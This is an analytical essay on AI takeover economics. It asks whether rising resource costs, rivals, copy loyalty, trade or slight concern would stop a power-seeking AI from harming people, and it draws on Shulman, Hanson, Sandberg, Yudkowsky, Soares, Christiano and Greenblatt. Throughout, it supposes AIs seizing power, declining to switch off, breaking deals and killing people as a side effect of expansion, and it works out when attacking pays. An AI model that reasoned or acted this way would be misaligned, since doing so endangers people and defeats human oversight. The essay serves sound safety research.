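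An AI might be able to gain power without creating a successor. If it can learn to persuade or fight while keeping its original goal, there is no successor to threaten it, and the earlier result applies again. Gans leaves open whether an AI can ensure that its improved version keeps its original goals.

An AI might also be able to give its successor the right goal. Gans considers a specialist that gathers resources and hands them over. He argues that it should switch itself off once the job is done, but won't if it thinks there is any chance it will be needed again. It may also go on using resources to gain power in case it needs more. This is similar to the agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, and even a small cost to carrying on could stop either of them.

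Copying is a more serious difficulty for the argument. An exact copy of an AI whose goal is to make paperclips has that goal too, so the two have no conflict of interest unless the goal refers to the AI itself, as in "paperclips made by me". Although each copy is no cleverer than the original, a million copies could be much more powerful than one. Gans's argument is more persuasive if the AI has to train a more capable system and can check that system's goals no better than people can.

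The paperclip maker might still build a successor that could turn out to be disloyal. Gans's specialist is certain to be disloyal, so switching it on yields no paperclips. But if a loyal successor would yield a thousand times as many paperclips as the AI could make alone, an AI that values every paperclip equally should build it as long as the chance of loyalty is better than one in a thousand. A more risk-averse AI would require a higher chance.

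### Resistance can weaken as rivals fall

In Gans's model, the cost of power never falls from one step to the next. Real resistance may be strongest at the start, however, because a defeated rival can't help the others and the winner can use what it has captured against those that remain.

Suppose ten rivals hold 10 units of resources each and defend one another. Defeating one uses 1.5 units for every rival not yet defeated. The first conquest uses 15 units and brings in 10. The fourth still results in a net loss of half a unit, but the fifth uses 9 units for a net gain of 1, and the last uses only 1.5. Taking all ten uses 82.5 units and yields 100. An agent that considered one rival at a time would never begin, but one that planned ahead would take on all ten if it started with 21 units to cover the early fights.

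Like the layer of hard rock above an easy deposit, this kind of resistance determines only whether the agent starts. If each conquest cost 1.9 units per remaining rival, the whole campaign would cost 104.5 units, and the agent would leave everyone alone. A fairly small change in the defenders' strength can therefore determine whether the agent conquers all of them or none.

The cost may not fall, however. Rivals who ignored the agent at first might arm themselves once they saw what happened to the first victim. If the other nine doubled their efforts, defeating them would use 135 units and bring in only 90.

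Power may also become more valuable as an agent gets close to having all of it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what an agent will choose if we know almost nothing about its goals. The proof compares two abilities, neither of which counts as more power for every goal. With ten equally likely outcomes, the first lets an agent rule out one and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent, with the rest at about 8 per cent each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first ability, because it removes the danger entirely, while an agent that only wants to bring one about prefers the second, because the first would give it only an 11 per cent chance.

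The difficulty disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which the paper defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, if it maximizes expected utility, it can't do better than that. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so power-seeking is easier to predict in an agent that has a good chance of getting it. The paper allows exceptions for agents that already expect to do very well without power, or that would have to give up a great deal to get it. The result predicts much less in a world of many strong agents, where none can expect to come close to absolute power and trying is dangerous.

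An agent can gain power without taking it from others. In the paper's example, friends sharing a pizza can each get whatever topping they ask for if none of them minds what goes on it. They lose this power when they want different toppings and refuse to give way. The paper doesn't establish when an agent seeking power would also want to take it from others, so it doesn't show that attacking people is a common instrumental goal.

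### Cooperation as the alternative

An agent deciding whether to attack also has to consider what it could get peacefully. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, compares the expected value of cooperation with that of aggression. He argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening in AIs that might defeat humanity but can't be confident of it. Such an AI is less likely to win and also has less reason to prefer fighting to cooperation.

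An attack is a gamble like the earlier ones. If C is the value of cooperating, S the value of a successful attack, F the value of a failed one and p the chance of success, the agent does better by attacking only if

p > (C − F)/(S − F).

Suppose victory would bring a million units and defeat would leave the agent with nothing. The table gives the chance of victory above which the agent should attack, for the same goals as in the earlier gambles. In the last column, the agent thinks there is only an even chance that people will keep their promise.

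| Goal | 1,000 units, certain | 2,000 units, certain | 1,000 units, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: R | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Diminishing: √R | 3.2% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Bounded: R/(R + 10) | 99.0% | 99.5% | 49.5% |
| Satiable: needs 32 units | never | never | 50% |

People have almost no hope of keeping an agent with a linear goal peaceful by offering it a share, because they would have to give it half a million units to make it refuse an even chance of victory. An agent with modest demands has almost nothing to gain from conquest, so a small share of the total is enough to keep it peaceful. Shulman suggests that if developers can't make AIs robustly safe, they could still reduce the risk by building AIs whose demands can be met with few resources.

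For these modest agents, the credibility of an offer matters far more than its size. Doubling the offer raises the bounded agent's threshold by only half a percentage point, while making a doubtful promise certain doubles the threshold. Shulman also recommends credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could win by force.

Such commitments are hard to make. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes two countries that both claim a holy site they can't divide. They could avoid a war by drawing lots, but the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it. A deal with an AI has this problem on both sides. People could stop paying once the AI had given up its means of attack, and an AI that was growing stronger could break the deal once its chance of victory passed the threshold.

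The defender can also make victory worth less. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could destroy its own resources before an invader took them. The invader would then have used up resources on the attack and gained none. An invader that wanted only resources would have no reason to attack if it believed the defender would do this, though one that wanted to remove a rival might attack anyway.

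### Racing rivals for resources

Rivals can also make an agent expand further than it would alone. Suppose an agent's nth source yields one unit and takes 0.01n units to acquire. Alone, the agent stops at the 100th source, with a net yield of 49.5 units. But suppose a rival will take any source the agent leaves, and the strength the rival gains from each one would make the agent lose 0.5 units. Each source is then worth 1.5 units to the agent, one from the yield and 0.5 from the loss avoided, so it continues to the 150th. Each of the last 50 sources takes more to acquire than it yields, and the agent's net yield falls to about 37 units.

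This agent expands to deny resources to its rival. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Hanson (1998) describes a race in which nobody needs to have that aim. Colonists send "seeds" to distant "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, and Hanson sees no obvious way to enforce a claim to an empty one when the claimants travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Colonies differ in their values and act independently. After enough generations, those at the frontier will be the descendants of whoever moved fastest, whatever most colonists wanted at the start.

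The frontier gains very little from this activity. Suppose a colony can launch a thousand seeds and one in a hundred survives, giving it ten daughter colonies. Another colony could leave sooner, or send its seeds further, at a survival rate of one in a thousand. It would have only one daughter colony, but that daughter would be ahead. Selection keeps favouring this trade-off until the average frontier colony uses everything it has to produce a single successor. A colony that kept some resources to make paperclips would fall behind.

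Hanson also calculates how much frontier colonists would spend on tougher seeds. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives the trip, halving that danger raises the chance of survival to one in a million. A colony would therefore spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

Colonists at the frontier of this race can't wait for a slow project, such as taking a star apart, so they take what supports rapid growth and leave the rest. Hanson compares them to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. He allows that slower waves of colonists with other values might later use what was left, but he doesn't model them in detail.

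Sandberg doubts that racing would waste much. He assumes that a group can convert mass perfectly into energy and divides its mass between making probes and launching them. If it turns a fraction f of its mass into probes, they leave at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. With half the mass in probes, they travel at 87 per cent of light speed, and with a tenth, at 99.5 per cent. Using still more of the mass for the launch soon adds almost no speed, since no probe can reach the speed of light.

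A group racing for distant resources may also do better by gathering nearby ones first. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources sends probes at 83 per cent of light speed and reaches a target 200 light-years away in 240 years. A poorer group, limited to 55 per cent of light speed, would need about 360 years. But if it first collects resources from nearby stars and then launches faster probes, it can arrive in 214 years. To win, it must gather for at least 7 years but no more than about 40, after which the other group's head start is too large. The richer group could have prevented this by taking the nearby stars itself, so a race for distant resources also gives both sides a reason to take nearby ones early.

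Sandberg makes an exception for rivals who have both reached the highest practical speed. Neither can then win by going faster, so each may send large numbers of probes as "lottery tickets" in the hope that one arrives first. *The Great Filter* similarly predicts that competition will produce faster and riskier probes on longer journeys. Sandberg worries more about when competitors use resources than about how many they use to travel. He estimates that if conflict makes them use energy now instead of saving it for a much colder universe, they could get 10³⁰ times less value from it.

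Sandberg and Hanson disagree largely because they assume different numbers of generations. Hanson's colonists make many fairly short hops, so selection has time to change what they want. Sandberg assumes a few very long hops, all launched by a group with a clear goal. His account seems to better fit a single agent whose probes share its goal. If the probes stop sharing that goal, they become rivals, and Hanson's race can begin among them.

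### Keeping copies loyal

Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that how an expanding civilisation behaves depends on how strongly its members coordinate. In biology, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but they compete on larger scales. An AI that can copy itself may coordinate much better, though doing so would probably still take some resources.

Supervision need not take up a larger share of the agent's resources as the agent grows. If each inspector can watch ten copies or ten other inspectors, the agent needs about one inspector for every nine copies, however many copies it has. The damage from a failure is a bigger problem, because a disloyal copy has the agent's own technology and can attack what the agent already holds.

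The paperclip maker's probes weigh 10,000 tonnes and its asteroids yield a million tonnes each. If one copy in a hundred rebels and seizes its asteroid, the agent loses little, since the next probe still brings in an average of 980,000 tonnes, net of its own mass. But if a rebel could also destroy everything the agent holds, then once the agent has about 98 asteroids, a 1 per cent chance of losing them all outweighs the expected gain from another. This case does satisfy premise 1, because the agent has more to lose with every asteroid it adds. Cutting the chance of rebellion to one in ten thousand raises the stopping point to about 9,900 asteroids.

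If no rebel could destroy more than 50 million tonnes, the expected loss from each new copy would never exceed 500,000 tonnes, and the agent would keep expanding with no stopping point. Distance may limit the damage in this way. A rebel 100 light-years away has a long way to go before it can harm the agent's other colonies, and loyal copies nearby could stop it. It is also hard to punish, however, because the news takes a century to arrive and a force travelling at half the speed of light takes another two centuries.

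How much an agent loses from disloyalty also depends on its goal. An agent that wants paperclips to exist, no matter where, has little reason to mind if a distant copy ignores its orders, as long as the copy keeps making paperclips. An agent that wants to control its colonies, or to use their resources at home, loses the whole value of any colony that breaks away.

Sandberg warns that groups can't enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad rules set before they lose contact could cause major waste. An agent would have to build any limit on expansion into its copies before they left. A copy whose values had drifted might ignore that limit and keep expanding after the original had stopped.

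## Whether a limit on expansion would spare the Earth

Premise 5 of the economist's objection is that rising costs would stop an agent early enough to matter for human safety. An agent that compares costs takes the resources that are easiest to acquire first. For an agent built on Earth, nearly all of those are on Earth, and people already use many of them. The agent could therefore stop before it reached even another planet and still have taken what people need.

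### The cheapest resources are close to people

Ricardo's farmers used the best land first. The paperclip maker would likewise start with the best iron, which may be in bridges and other structures rather than in the ground. A steel bridge is almost pure metal, while more than a third of good iron ore is other material. Copper wire is an even better source, since each tonne saves the agent from crushing 179 tonnes of average ore. Working mines, power stations and factories already have roads and cables, and flat land near a power line suits solar panels as well as crops. An agent that left all this to people would have to start with worse sources.

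On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even an AI that a few solar systems would fully satisfy would begin its work on Earth. The most straightforward way for it to reach those solar systems would be to extract the Earth's resources. People would die because they were "at ground zero", even though the AI could have achieved its goal without harming them.

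People can be worse off if resources are much harder to get beyond the Earth. Suppose an agent needs 90 units of metal and wants to use as little machine time as possible. The first unit from the Earth takes one hour, the second takes two, and so on, while every unit from space takes the same amount of time. People can manage as long as the agent takes no more than 40 units from the Earth.

| Machine time for each unit from space | Units from the Earth | Units from space |
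|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 10 | 80 |
| 40 hours | 40 | 50 |
| 70 hours | 70 | 20 |
| 90 hours or more | 90 | 0 |

People are safe only in the first two rows. If an economist is right that asteroids will be too expensive to mine, this agent will dig up more of the Earth instead.

The paperclip maker, by contrast, has a linear goal, so it takes every source on Earth with a positive net yield. The cost of mining asteroids doesn't change how much it takes from the Earth. A high cost of space travel would therefore protect Mars but not the Earth from the paperclip maker.

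### Where the limit would have to fall

If rising costs stopped the agent from expanding before its use of resources conflicted with human needs, they would protect people. For example, an agent whose costs rose sharply after its first few mines and power stations might leave plenty for everyone else.

A limit on expansion would have to be very low to spare the Earth if the agent works on the Earth's surface. In Balbi and Lingam's simple model, 10,400 terawatts of waste heat would warm the surface by 6°C. That is about 550 times as much power as people use now, but only 2.7 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's output. An agent that stopped at one part in 10 billion would warm the Earth by about 20°C if it used that power on the ground, even though its expansion would seem modest compared with that of an agent that takes Mercury apart. The same power used far out in space would hardly affect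 the Earth's temperature.

An agent could also kill everyone without taking anything from the Earth. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that the planet would freeze if an AI enclosed the Sun in collectors. If the costs of acquiring resources rose steeply on Earth but stayed low in space, an AI might therefore leave the Earth's crust intact and still kill everyone by blocking the sunlight.

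The limit would also have to hold for every powerful agent, or the restrained ones would have to stop the others. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. Its developer would consider that a failure and build another AI.

### A very small part of what is available

The best argument for expecting the Earth to survive is that space holds far more resources. By Ord's figures, all the galaxies within reach give off about 2 × 10²⁹ times as much power as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An agent that could easily expand into space would therefore lose very little by leaving the Earth alone. This argument is hard to reconcile with the economist's objection because it assumes that expansion is easy, but it would also lead to premise 5's reassuring conclusion.

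Yudkowsky says it is common among effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, and he replies with a calculation. The Earth, with radius R, blocks a disc of area πR² out of a sphere of area 4πd² around the Sun, where d is its distance from the Sun. With both lengths in kilometres, its share of the Sun's light is

R² / (4d²) = 6,370² / (4 × 149,600,000²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or 4.5 parts in 10 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to give up this share of its income to leave a gap for the Earth.

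Yudkowsky compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, and nobody should expect Arnault to send them $77 just because he is rich. Even if he gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, far fewer than the number of things he could spend it on. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault could pay $77 for something he wanted, but that being rich doesn't make him want to give the money away.

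He adds that if an AI did care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. At 100 watts each, all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, or 2 parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. (Growing the food would take much more sunlight than that, but still a small part of what the Earth receives.)

This is a good reply to anyone who relies only on the size of space. Space is so large that sparing the Earth would mean giving up only a tiny share of the available resources, but an agent that doesn't care about people has no reason to give up even that. The comparison with Arnault is a little unfair, though, because he would be giving away money he already has, while the agent would have to use resources to take the Earth from people.

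Soares argues that an indifferent agent can harvest both the Earth and the Sun, so it would still have reason to harvest the Earth if the Earth's net yield were positive. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of chimpanzees. Some people work hard to protect chimpanzees, and people have plenty of land elsewhere, but both chimpanzee species are endangered because people also want their land and wood and can take them without giving up what they already have.

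Some parts of the Earth, such as iron 2,000 kilometres down, could plausibly take more resources to extract than they would yield. That is hard to believe of the surface, where people already get a net yield with much worse machines than the agent would have.

The Earth's share also depends on what the agent wants. The planet holds a little under a thousandth as much iron as the Sun. If a paperclip maker could mine the Sun but not leave the solar system, leaving all the Earth's iron alone would mean giving up a share more than a million times larger than 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

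### Whether people could pay

People might give an indifferent agent a reason to spare them by trading with it. Under Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person uses 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a cat video. If the person swaps a video for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to get the hamburgers instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

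The AI gains 10 joules from this trade. If it could take the person's 10,000 joules instead, it could make 500 videos, and the theory doesn't rule this out. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's model compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that both parties own themselves and can refuse.

Yudkowsky similarly objects that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour will go on existing. When cars replaced horses, it wasn't always profitable to buy a horse enough hay to live on. For trade to save the Earth, people would have to turn its sunlight into something the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same sunlight, which Yudkowsky thinks would be rather odd. In the hamburger example, a person's body uses about 8.6 million joules a day. At 10 joules saved per video, the person would have to supply 864,000 videos a day to offset that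 energy use.

Some writers on economics are more hopeful. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* argues that AI has an opportunity cost. The computing power needed for a radiologist's more complicated work could diagnose thousands of other scans instead, so it makes sense to leave that work to the radiologist. But the article notes that the theory doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains, and that very cheap computing could undermine wages. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* predicts that people will do better than horses did because people are far from perfect substitutes for AI, but concedes that people could be guaranteed work and still not earn enough to eat.

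These arguments are reasonable for an economy in which the law protects people's property. They are much less reassuring about an agent that could easily take the Earth by force.

### The cost of waiting

An agent that spares the Earth permanently gives up the sunlight and matter it leaves unused. It might also have to build more slowly while its industry is still on Earth, to keep the planet habitable, and it could lose far more from this delay than from giving up the sunlight.

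Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, guessed in a comment on Soares's post that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. He expected that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI by closer to a month than a year. He also thought fast industrial growth was much more likely to ruin the climate than collectors around the Sun were to freeze the planet. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, similarly puts the delay at probably less than a month and the resources lost at well under a billionth of what AIs could eventually reach.

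Ord's figures support this for an agent that doesn't discount the future. About one in 5 billion reachable galaxies becomes unreachable each year, so a month's delay loses about one in 60 billion.

| What the agent gives up | Share of all it could gain |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight forever, no discount rate | 5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| One month, no discount rate | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One month, discount rate of 1 per cent a year | 8 × 10⁻⁴ |

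An AI that discounts the future loses much more by waiting. Greenblatt warns that slight concern for people might not save them if the AI would lose much more than a millionth of everything it valued by waiting a month. At a discount rate of only 0.0012 per cent a year, it would lose a millionth in that time. Impatience can keep an agent from flying to distant galaxies, but it also gives the agent a stronger reason not to wait for people on Earth. Greenblatt adds that most kinds of impatience would make an AI less interested in seizing power and more willing to accept a deal from people.

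The length of the delay depends on how much industry the agent needs before it can leave. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for taking Mercury apart starts with one square kilometre of solar panels, and building those would hardly disturb anyone. But if the agent needed a thousand times the world's present power before it could leave, its power use would exceed the level that warms the Earth's surface by 6°C. A high cost of getting into space would therefore hurt people too, because it would keep the agent's industry on Earth longer.

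The Earth's resources are also worth most to the agent at the start. By Benson-Tilsen and Soares's figure, the plants and other living matter on land hold about as much energy as the world now uses in 25 years. The Sun gives off that much in less than 40 millionths of a second. Soares argues that even a small early boost could let an AI reach extra galaxies before they moved out of range. Christiano agrees that burning living matter would speed up development slightly, but calls the gain a rounding error compared with the month's delay.

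Competition from rivals could increase what an AI loses by waiting more than any other factor. Christiano thinks that if people die after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is that powerful AIs are fighting one another. These AIs would lose almost nothing as a group if they all waited a few days, but one that waited alone could lose a large share to the others. If an AI paused for a month and a rival didn't, it would fall about 6 per cent behind if industry doubled every year, and the rival would be twice its size if industry doubled every month.

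### Whether slight concern would be enough

An AI that had no rivals and was not very impatient could spare people by giving up so little that even a faint preference for doing so might be enough. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most human societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, or on respecting gods they strongly doubt exist. He sees many ways an AI might come to care a little about the civilisation that built it, though he warns that it might also come to dislike people slightly.

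Soares had given another reason a superintelligence might kill people, which is that they might build a rival to it. Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, replied that several superintelligent AI police for every person would use little energy compared with that person's body.

Soares answered that he was only asking what a completely indifferent AI would do. He thinks making an AI care even slightly is almost as hard as making it fully share human goals. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website, he and Yudkowsky argue that the concern would also have to take exactly the right form. An AI that spent a billionth of its resources on "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish, including somebody's wish to destroy humanity. If it counted nearly all living things equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, the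 most numerous animals. An AI might also want to edit people, much as people might edit painful parasites out of nature.

Yudkowsky and Soares present these as illustrations, not predictions. The examples give good reason to doubt that slight concern would lead to a good future, but weaker reason to expect everyone to die, since people survive in several of them. Greenblatt also distinguishes sparing people from sparing the Earth. An AI with very little concern for people might keep them alive in shelters while it boiled the oceans. It might also scan their brains and run them as software, which he thinks could take about a trillionth of its resources.

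A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a small share of one's resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a world with people in it and still choose an extra galaxy over them. Greenblatt replied that he meant a stronger kind of concern, which would lead an AI to give up a fixed share of its resources however rich it became. He thinks this is fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader doubted that the usual ways of training AI would produce this kind of concern.

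Greenblatt also thinks others, such as aliens that an AI met later, might trade with it to keep people alive. In the comments on his notes, he gave about a 35 per cent chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on this. He gave about a 75 per cent chance that trade would provide the incentive, provided the AIs took such deals seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. One reader put the chance of an AI caring even a little, for any of these reasons, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. All these numbers are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the topic very speculative. He now puts the chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of people after an AI takeover at about 35 per cent, up from about 25 per cent.

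An AI whose concern for people stayed fixed as its wealth grew might still spare them once its industry had moved into space. Suppose it valued human survival as much as a thousandth of a galaxy. The sunlight reaching the Earth is only about 5 × 10⁻²¹ of the power of a galaxy like the Milky Way, so the AI would readily leave it to people. But it would not delay its expansion by a month for their sake, because even an AI that doesn't discount the future would lose about a quarter of a galaxy by waiting that long. People would therefore be in most danger while the AI's factories were still on Earth.
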